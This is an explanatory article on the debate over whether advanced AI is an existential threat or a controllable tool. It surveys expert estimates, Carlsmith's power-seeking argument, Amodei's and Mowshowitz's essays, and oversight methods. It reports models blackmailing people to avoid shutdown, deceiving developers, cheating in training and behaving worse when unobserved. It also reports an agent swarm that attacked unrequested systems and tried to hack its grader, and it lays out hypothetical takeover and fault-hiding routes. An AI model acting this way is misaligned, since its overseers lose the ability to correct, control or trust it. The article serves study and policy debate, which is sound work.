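# AI systems and robot swarms: existential threats or tools, and how the dispute shapes policy

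## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people need intelligence to do, such as writing programs, proving theorems or picking out a vehicle in a camera image. Since the early 2020s, researchers, company heads and officials have argued publicly about what kind of danger it poses. Some believe that advanced AI, or fleets of armed machines it directs, could kill everyone or end human control over the future. Others believe that AI is a tool people can control, and that the danger comes from who uses it and how carelessly. Governments have to choose laws, budgets and military plans while the argument continues.

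Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. In May 2023, many of the best-known scientists in the field signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites two computer scientists with opposing estimates. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. Such an estimate, known in the field as a "p(doom)", is a best guess, and nobody has a scientific way to calculate the odds, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", according to *Views on AI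 Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

### What makes a threat existential

An existential threat is something that could kill all humans or permanently destroy humanity's ability to steer its own future. A disaster that people recover from does not count, even if it kills hundreds of millions. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes a similar distinction between "endurable" disasters, after which people rebuild or find ways to cope, and "terminal" ones, which annihilate their victims or cripple them for good.

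*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) quotes a thought experiment by Derek Parfit to explain why extinction is treated differently from other catastrophes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between the first two is greater. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was much greater, because the survivors of a 99% war could repopulate a planet that will stay habitable for perhaps a billion years. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people at a time can live on Earth for that long, some 10^16 lives lie ahead, and cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 10^8 lives in expectation. Someone can therefore think extinction very unlikely and still want preventing it to be a top priority. The calculation assumes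 that possible future people count as much as living ones. Bostrom states this assumption, and many people reject it, though they may still object to the death of everyone now alive.

Definitions of existential risk vary, and the differences matter for policy. Bostrom also counts permanent stagnation, so a world regime that blocked new technology forever could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Congress defined the term much more narrowly. In the U.S. Code, "existential risk" means only the potential for human extinction, while a separate term, "global catastrophic risk", covers events that seriously harm or set back civilization worldwide. A future in which everyone survives but can never again overrule machines would fit Bostrom's definition but not the one in U.S. law. Newspapers use the term more loosely than either. Lee (2026), in *How runaway AI agents could pose an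 existential threat to humanity*, calls bioterrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation and advanced weapons "existential threats", though people would survive most of what the article describes.

Misalignment and loss of control are two possible steps toward such an outcome. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of ends that its developers and users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, ties loss of control to systems that can evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. A misaligned system may be easy to switch off, and people may lose control of a single program only temporarily. Anyone who argues that misalignment would lead to extinction therefore has to defend each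 step separately. Many versions of this argument rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research faster.

### Tools and agents

A traveller going to the airport can use a map application, which works out the best route and displays it for the traveller to follow, change or ignore. A driverless taxi given the same destination drives there itself, choosing lanes and detours on the way. Both may use the same route-finding mathematics, but the application leaves the traveller to act on the result, while the taxi acts on it directly.

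Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the map example famous in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes him as saying that Google Maps has no reason to "trick" its user, since it displays information and leaves the choice to the person. Karnofsky agreed, according to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, that very capable agents would be dangerous, but he thought that nobody needed to build them. One difficulty is that people often want a system that acts for them, like the taxi, rather than one that only gives them information.

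By now they have it in software. An agent is an AI system that receives a goal and then chooses and carries out many steps towards it by itself. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a more mechanical definition, under which any AI system that can take actions counts, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. (Engineers call the functions through which it acts "tools", which does not help.)

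In the present dispute, a "tool" is a system whose goals people set and which people can direct, correct and stop. This definition is broader than Karnofsky's, and it can include agents, such as a driverless taxi that goes where its passenger asks and pulls over when told to. The disagreement is over whether agents stay tools as they become more capable.

"Swarm" causes worse confusion because it has two unrelated meanings. A robot swarm is a large number of physical machines, usually drones, that coordinate with one another without a person steering each one. An agent swarm is many copies of AI software working together on computers. Lee's article describes an example of each, both from Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models. In one, hackers targeted about 50 organisations using a lead agent that divided the work among sub-agents, which found more than a dozen unknown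 flaws in network equipment within a month. In the other, developers based in Russia used Anthropic's Claude model to write software for kamikaze drones that coordinate their attacks. Arguments about how fast one kind of swarm can multiply, or how to stop it, seldom apply to the other, because the drones need factories, batteries, explosives and somebody to bring them within range, while the hacking agents needed computers and a network connection.

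### Humans in, on and out of the loop

Militaries and their critics describe degrees of human control in terms of a loop, the cycle of decisions that leads to an action. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines three levels. With a human in the loop, a weapon selects targets and fires only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With humans out of the loop, it does both without human input.

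The US Defense Department's rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, follow roughly the same scale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A "fire and forget" missile counts as in the loop because a person chose the target, even though the missile guides itself there. The directive bans none of the three levels. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Congressional Research Service (2026) has told Congress that this phrase does not mean a human must be in the loop. A commander can exercise that judgment earlier, when deciding where, when and why to use the weapon.

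Major Jason DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, thinks the three labels tell people very little, partly because the label depends on which process is being described. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, since the driver steers and decides when to switch the system on. If the process is keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, the same driver is only on the loop. DiNapoli cites a Defense Department official who worked through a hypothetical drone swarm and found that any of the three labels could fit it. DiNapoli also objects that the labels set no minimum quality for the human's part, so an operator with two seconds to veto a strike still counts as on the loop. Human Rights Watch had recognized this problem in 2012, and treated a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was limited enough.

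Software agents raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Anthropic sampled nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built, and found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, though this is a broad category and Claude did the classifying. The company's data on its own programming agent, Claude Code, is more informative. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They have moved from being in the loop, approving each action, to being on the loop, monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. Anthropic reasonably interprets the interruptions as a sign of active supervision, but they don't show how many mistakes users missed.

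### Three claims inside "AI is a tool"

People who call AI a tool may be describing current AI, predicting what it will be in the foreseeable future, or prescribing how to treat it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and are unusually open about making all three claims. They call AI a tool "that we can and should remain in control of", where "can" is part of the prediction and "should" is part of the prescription.

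The claim that AI systems are tools describes present systems and makes a prediction about future ones, and different evidence bears on each part. Observers can check the description against what systems do now. The Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which AI agents went beyond their instructions, is relevant mainly to this part. Good behaviour by present systems cannot prove the prediction, because the systems it concerns do not exist yet. Many people who fear extinction accept that older chatbots were tools but deny that their successors will be. One of Field's respondents complained that outsiders assume such warnings are only about today's language models.

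People can argue that AI should be kept a tool without predicting that it will remain one. Karnofsky feared capable agents, so he wanted developers to build tools instead. Others may think that AI will escape human control unless governments act, and conclude that governments must force it to remain a tool. When a company head or a minister says that AI "is just a tool", they may mean that it is one now, that it will remain one, or that it should be kept one.

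### How experts divide

Field's survey is the main attempt to find out whether people who hold one of these beliefs tend to hold the others. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. Field used a language model to extract the main objections to worrying about AI from transcripts of 42 interviews with AI experts, then turned them into nine statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short text, and rated the statements again.

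Respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that others overstate the catastrophic risks and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. The other is the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view, in which advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The table shows the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement before the reading, then the average rating in each professional group.

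| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
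| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Respondents disagreed most sharply about the statement on the off switch. Its average rating was 3.4 among those who wanted artificial general intelligence "soon" and 1.8 among those who wanted nobody ever to build it. Field defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

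The bundles are clusters of opinions rather than camps of people. Field found them by correlating answers in pairs and linking those with a correlation of at least 0.25, and did not sort the respondents themselves into groups. Many people evidently hold some opinions from both. Industry respondents, for example, leaned towards agreeing both that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that self-preservation drives will emerge. If 43% think others overstate the risks and 77% want researchers to be concerned about them, at least a fifth of the sample must think both.

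Field suspects that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Only 21% had a good or fair knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had even heard of it, which does not match the body of the paper.) But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and the correlations are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlates at −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Field also assigned respondents texts at random, using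 three warnings about technology and one ordinary news story, and none changed opinion by a statistically significant amount. That result counts somewhat against the explanation, though respondents could not learn much from five minutes of reading.

The sample is the larger problem. About one person in ten replied, perhaps because the subject already interested them, and only 87 reached the final third of the survey. At most ten were safety researchers, and their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were seven. Most of these researchers came from the fellowship programme that paid for the study. The answers also predate the incidents of 2026, and Field warns that breakthroughs can change expert opinion quickly. Although the survey is good evidence that the beliefs tend to occur together, it doesn't reliably show how many experts hold them.

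Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most. About 3% named existential risk, while malicious use and misuse each drew about 10%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked their top three concerns for the years to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer. These results fit the tool view, since people are the danger in most of these answers. They are also consistent with the 5% median from 2023, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud next year.

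### When a government means it

Politicians call many things a top priority. Five signs help to tell whether a government treats something as a top security priority in practice:

1. Its strategy documents rank the matter near the top, and do not merely mention it in a list.
2. The official in charge has direct access to the head of government and can give orders to other departments.
3. It spends money on the scale of its other security priorities.
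4. It has taken legal powers to inspect, forbid or compel, and uses them.
5. Its intelligence agencies rank the matter among the main threats to the country.

None of these shows whether the government fears AI itself or a rival with better AI, because either fear can produce the same budget line.

Since 2022, the American law that defines existential risk has listed threats from emerging technologies beside nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes. It puts the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency in charge of an assessment, and has them consult officials ranging from the president's national security adviser to the director of the Geological Survey. It does not name the director of national intelligence among those officials, though it leaves room for others. The law requires a report to Congress once every ten years.

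## The case that advanced AI is an existential threat

People who think advanced AI could end human control expect developers to build very capable agents, some of which will pursue goals nobody intended. They argue that such an agent would have reasons to take power from people and keep it, usually without assuming that it would hate anyone. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke this argument into six premises and put a probability on each, so that readers could see which premise they doubted.

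The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some work that brings power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. Their model is accurate enough to represent what they would gain from power over people. A chess program makes plans, but it lacks the third property because its model covers only the board.

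### Why developers build agents

Carlsmith's main reason for expecting AI systems that plan is that they would be useful. Many valuable tasks, such as running a company or designing an experiment, require predicting the results of different actions and choosing among them. Building agents may also be the cheapest way to get systems that do other things. Similarly, if people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though no customer wants them to be flammable. Planning might even emerge without developers intending it, for instance in a system trained only to predict text.

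An economy could instead run on narrow programs. To replace a chief executive, a company might use one program to propose plans, a second to predict earnings, a third to predict whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth to divide the work. None of the four pursues profit alone, but together they behave like an agent that does. People could do some of the checking, though Carlsmith expects competition to push them out as they become the slowest part of the process. He also admits that people have often guessed wrong about which abilities a task requires, and he gives a 20% chance that developers would have no strong incentive to build such agents. Companies now sell agents widely, so this step is much easier to defend than it was in 2021.

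### Why training may leave the wrong goals

A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is not misaligned, since it was pursuing the right goal. Carlsmith compares this kind of failure to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misalignment to an employee stealing from the company.

Developers adjust a modern AI system automatically until its behaviour scores well on some measure, rather than writing its goals line by line. Systems with different goals can get the same score. For example, a system that aims to do the job well and one that aims to satisfy its examiners may behave identically as long as the examiners can see everything.

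In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes training as closer to growing something than to building it, and supports this with experiments on the company's Claude models. When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, it deceived and undermined Anthropic employees. When they told it that it would be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and other companies' models often did the same. Researchers also told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where it could. It cheated, then became destructive in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a "bad person". Anthropic fixed this by telling the model to cheat whenever it could, so that cheating no longer counted as misbehaviour.

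Critics say that researchers build such scenes to entrap the models. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used real production training environments. Those environments make that experiment the best evidence of the three, although it also shows developers finding and fixing a fault. Tests before release are less reassuring than they seem, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internals so that it would believe nobody was evaluating it, its behaviour got worse.

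### Instrumental convergence

A faulty goal alone does not make an AI system a threat to everyone. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its goals, sends power only to town A during certain storms. This harms town B but does not endanger humanity's future. The argument for existential risk therefore depends on a reason to think that systems with faulty goals would also seek power.

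Instrumental convergence is meant to supply that reason. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2014 argued that the same few things help with almost any goal. Bostrom's list has five entries:

- staying in existence
- keeping its present goals
- becoming more intelligent
- getting better technology
- acquiring resources

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down even without a survival instinct. Likewise, if the grid controller can foresee that an engineer who spots the fault will correct it, and that less power will then go to town A, it has a reason to hide the fault from the engineer. It has a similar reason to take over more computers, which would help it plan for storms.

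OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, produced a small example of AI systems acquiring resources when it trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated room. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned from the game itself that it was useful to seize blocks and ramps. The hiders even locked away ramps they didn't need, because the seekers could climb them. But the game was very simple, nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour, and it's unclear how much planning was involved.

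One objection is that humans have goals too, and most of them do not try to take over anything. Carlsmith answers that most people have little chance of succeeding. Few devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but almost anyone would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, and a very capable AI system might be able to gain power that easily. The reply is fair but incomplete, because many people would also refuse power that they could get only by hurting someone. Carlsmith accepts that ethics is part of what restrains them.

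Others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, trace the human appetite for power to evolution, which AI systems did not go through. If this means only that machines lack ambition, it doesn't answer the argument, because the grid controller needs none. The objection is stronger as a point about training. Evolution often rewarded the pursuit of power, but developers can penalize it and might produce systems that never consider such plans. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously and treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false. But he doubts that a system could understand power well enough to do its job yet consistently overlook how useful power would be to it. He names this part of the argument as one of the most likely to mislead.

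### How a takeover could succeed and last

Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in one country around 2027 and working ten times as fast as everyone else. This "country of geniuses in a datacenter" stands for many copies of one future AI model. The copies would have no bodies, but they could operate existing robots and vehicles. They could also get people to do physical work for them, since many people already work for others they have never met. Amodei thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it tried. Rival AI systems might not stop it, because companies train their models in similar ways and many could share the same flaw.

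Carlsmith is less sure that an attempt would succeed. He expects smaller failures first, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and expects people to respond with recalls, laws and treaties. Nuclear accidents led several countries to build fewer reactors, and societies have largely avoided human cloning. Such corrections could still fail. AI capabilities might grow faster than people learn from failures, or safe systems might cost so much more than risky ones that cautious companies lose the market. Correction would be hardest if an agent behaved well for years because open defiance was still too risky, since people would get no warning from it.

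The reasoning that an AI agent would seek power also implies that the resulting disaster would be permanent. An agent that had gained power would have every reason to keep it, and could copy itself to places its opponents cannot reach. Survivors of an ordinary disaster are free to rebuild, even if the work is as hard as cleaning up nuclear contamination, but here an agent more capable than the survivors would be working to stop them.

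### Carlsmith's calculation

Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance that all the premises hold by 2070. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, about the same premises. Carlsmith reports their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

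| Premise, given those above it | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 20.8% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% |
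| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which he rounded to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The calculation is now dated, because its first two premises were forecasts about things that companies have since begun doing. Treating both premises as certain and keeping his other figures would raise the product to 9.9%.

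Disagreement over the fifth premise changes the estimate most. Raising either the third or the fifth premise from 40% to certainty would lift the product to 12.8%, but informed people disagree most about the fifth. Replacing only Carlsmith's 40% for that premise with the superforecasters' 5% cuts the result from 5.1% to 0.6%. The superforecasters thought the first three premises were twice as likely as Carlsmith did to all be true. They expected people to build dangerous systems and then contain them. They also disagreed with Carlsmith about the sixth premise, but Carlsmith considers that largely an ethical question, on which a good forecasting record counts for less.

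Multiplying the probabilities of successive premises can mislead, an error that Yudkowsky, one of the argument's best-known defenders, calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so every extra premise tends to lower the total. Someone who gives each of six premises 90% ends up at 53%, and at 26% with 80% each, perhaps without ever having thought the conclusion doubtful. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate a later one. If misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, then safety work has gone badly and governments have failed to react, and both facts should raise the estimate for the next premise. Catastrophe might also arrive by a route that skips a premise, which makes the product a lower bound.

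Carlsmith lists all these problems himself, and adds that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. His three-premise version also gives about 5%, but he chose its figures to agree with the longer one, so it is not an independent check. The superforecasters' figures for the separate premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their direct estimate for the whole argument was 1%. Part of that gap may arise because multiplying a group's median answers for each premise need not give its median answer for the whole argument. Carlsmith's own result ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high figures for each premise, so the calculation is more useful for finding where people disagree than for estimating the risk.

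### Certain catastrophe or avoidable risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute that Karnofsky criticized, hold the strongest version of the view. The "it" in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at almost every mental task) built with anything like present methods. In Carlsmith's terms, they consider the later premises nearly certain once somebody builds such a system. They think a company's caution would help very little, because nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend.

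Amodei argues that AI models pick up strange behaviours for many reasons, that some of these behaviours will be persistent and coherent, and that some of those will be destructive. As models become more capable, one such behaviour might threaten humanity. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in the science fiction it was trained on, conclude from the way people treat animals that people should die, or decide that it is inside a video game whose object is to defeat everyone else. Amodei's argument does not require any one of these stories to be likely, only that intelligent, persistent agents are hard to control. He rejects the stronger claim that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", and in January 2026 he thought humanity's odds were good if it acted carefully.

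Yudkowsky and Soares think survival depends on nobody building superintelligence with today's methods, while Amodei thinks it depends on how people build it. In a second essay on pacing, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this and disagrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even the best practice Anthropic holds up as a model "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. He also points out that Amodei has to believe careful building can work, since Anthropic's strategy makes no sense otherwise. That is a reason to examine Amodei's optimism closely, but it does not show that he is wrong.

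### The quarrel over power-seeking

The two camps disagree most sharply about how much instrumental convergence establishes. In Amodei's account, the pessimists reason that developers train AI models on many kinds of tasks, that gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and that the models will therefore learn a general habit of seeking power and apply it to the real world. He objects that they mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for a proof. He writes that people who build AI systems keep finding that they cannot predict from first principles how a model will generalize from its training.

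Amodei thinks the argument tacitly assumes that a model is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Anthropic's research suggests instead that models first absorb a wide range of humanlike characters from human writing, and that later training selects among these characters more than it installs a new goal. Later training can also teach a model how to do its work, so the model doesn't have to derive every method from its goal.

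In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz calls this a "clear strawmanning" and quotes Yudkowsky's answer. Yudkowsky says pessimists often talk about a machine that wants only paperclips because one goal is easier to explain than a hundred. A machine that also wants staples and giant clocks will make a different mixture of things, but it will still want all the metal it can get.

Yudkowsky is right about the number of goals, but his answer does not address the other half of Amodei's objection, which is about whether an AI system will pursue its goals by whatever means work best. A person can want many things and still refuse to steal for any of them. Mowshowitz does address this, arguing that a system guided by virtue or by rules would also find reasons to become more powerful, and that present models' psychological complexity is a way of coping with their limitations. He expects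 the complexity to disappear as the limitations do, leaving a system that acts close to optimally. This is a prediction about systems more advanced than any that researchers have studied, so the humanlike characters of present models neither refute nor support it.

The pessimists argue openly for the link between capability and the pursuit of power, so it is unfair to call it a "hidden assumption", but they have not proved it. Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks it is a mistake to demand that proof, because a company that might destroy the world should have to show that it won't. His objection shifts the argument from what AI will do to who should bear the burden of uncertainty. Amodei is cautious on this question for a different reason, which is that regulation imposes costs on people who doubt the danger and who, he allows, may be right.

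### Why Amodei changed his mind

In January 2026, Amodei wanted limited laws that would make AI companies disclose more, with stronger rules to follow if stronger evidence appeared. By September he thought companies had to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He feared that recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. (In November the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, though sceptics credit growing spending on computing power.)

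His second reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. Amodei was struck that individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and that the swarm tried to hack the program grading its work. The damage was small, but he argues that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have done catastrophic harm. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

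Amodei forecasts what such a swarm could do but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Even if the forecast came true in full, it would fall short of the trillion dollars in damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and much further short of the fifth. People would suffer an enormous crime wave but could still replace the machines. The incident is good evidence for an earlier part of the argument, that agents can pursue goals nobody gave them and cooperate to achieve them. Amodei's fear about the later part is based on the speed of progress, because a world that needs a year to recover from one swarm may face a more capable one before the year is over.

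Amodei also changed his mind because he thinks a delay could now achieve more. In his view, pausing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers present models worth studying and believes that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He therefore proposes a three-step plan for pacing development, which starts with placing outside evaluators inside companies and ends with agreements between governments.

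### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI system rebelling. Suppose a company lets agents handle its purchasing because they are cheaper and faster than its staff, and its competitors have to follow. Ministries then use agents to supervise markets that have become too fast for officials, and armies use them for logistics. After twenty years, nobody can take the work back without causing shortages, and few people remember how to do it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, people lose much of that leverage, and institutions can drift away from human interests even if every AI system does what its user asked.

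Amodei considers a peaceful version of his country of geniuses, one that only takes part in the world economy, and worries that it would cause mass unemployment and concentrate wealth. Mowshowitz thinks this understates the problem, because systems that outperform people at everything would control a growing share of resources and therefore of power. They would take over simply by taking part in the economy. Carlsmith describes a pressure to remove slow humans from automated work, which would also shift control to AI systems. The experienced Claude Code users who have stopped approving each step are a mild early example, although they still step in.

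Carlsmith's 5% estimate excludes this route because his premises cover only systems that seek power in ways their designers did not intend. Rejecting instrumental convergence or solving misalignment therefore does not address the risk from this route.

The main difficulty for the gradual disempowerment argument is showing that the loss of human control would be permanent. Rich countries depend completely on electricity and still govern their power companies. People in a slowly automating society would keep their votes and legal ownership for a long time, and could see much of what was happening. Defenders of the argument reply that an electrical grid does not make decisions, whereas AI agents would be advising the voters, managing the property and drafting the laws that people might use to try to reverse course. Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right, provided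 people choose it knowing what they are doing. In a gradual disempowerment, people would choose every step but might never consider where the steps were leading.

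## The case that AI is a tool people can control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect people to stay in control of AI, even though its capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. They call AI "normal" because they group it with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that the word does not mean "mundane" or "predictable", as some readers had thought. Their central claim is that AI helps or harms people when somebody uses it, and that people can intervene at each of the many steps between a new capability and its use.

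### Why better methods change the world slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress in AI into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People and firms adopt the products, and eventually organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. Methods can improve within months, but the whole process took decades for earlier general-purpose technologies, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI.

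Electricity is their main example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, it barely showed up in productivity statistics. A steam-powered factory grouped its machines around the shafts and belts that one big engine turned, and owners who only swapped the engine for an electric motor gained little. The gains came when they rearranged the whole building around the production line, which also meant organising, hiring and training workers differently. Each industry had to work this out by experiment, and a better dynamo would not have helped much.

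Building self-driving cars was itself slow, taking more than two decades. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself and improving after each round. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive on harder roads, which produced better data, which improved the software. But unlike a lost chess game, a crash can kill someone, so each round could be only a little more ambitious than the last.

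Narayanan and Kapoor call this problem the "capability-reliability gap". A system may be able to do a task and still fail too often for anyone to depend on it. They expect the gap to slow agents that book travel or serve customers, too. In a later paper, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they and their coauthors propose that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy.

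Hospitals have learned to be careful with AI for similar reasons. The software company Epic sold them a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its training inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it had partly learned to predict what doctors already knew.

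### Capability and power

The argument for existential risk is that AI systems will gain power as they grow more capable, and that people will then lose control of them. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who fear superintelligence assume that very capable systems will become powerful whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. For example, a program that gives excellent investment advice has little power until somebody lets it move the money.

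Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will greatly outperform people who use AI themselves. Modern humans have roughly the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. They therefore think the fair comparison is between an AI system and people working with AI. Chess is an exception, because a human partner now adds almost nothing to a chess program. They attribute this to the program's speed and think few important tasks are like chess. When a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate only the part that needs it, and people control the rest.

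Comparing AI with people who use AI is open to challenge, because it makes it hard for AI ever to come out ahead. If the AI does nearly all the thinking and the person just approves the result, the pair is very capable, but the person is not in control in any useful sense. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that this describes a badly designed job, and much of their essay is about designing better ones.

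### Many kinds of control

Public debate concentrates on training models to be trustworthy and on having a person approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor think both have a limited role. Someone who must approve everything soon becomes a rubber stamp, or else the careful company loses to a less careful one. They prefer methods that other branches of engineering already use:

- Auditors test a system before release and at intervals afterwards.
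- Monitoring software alerts a person when the system behaves unusually.
- Circuit breakers halt the system when it crosses a set limit. Stock markets have them, and got new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading apparently played a part.
- Under the rule of "least privilege", the system gets access only to what its task requires.
- Designers make its actions reversible where they can.
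- A simpler and more reliable AI system checks the work of a more capable one.

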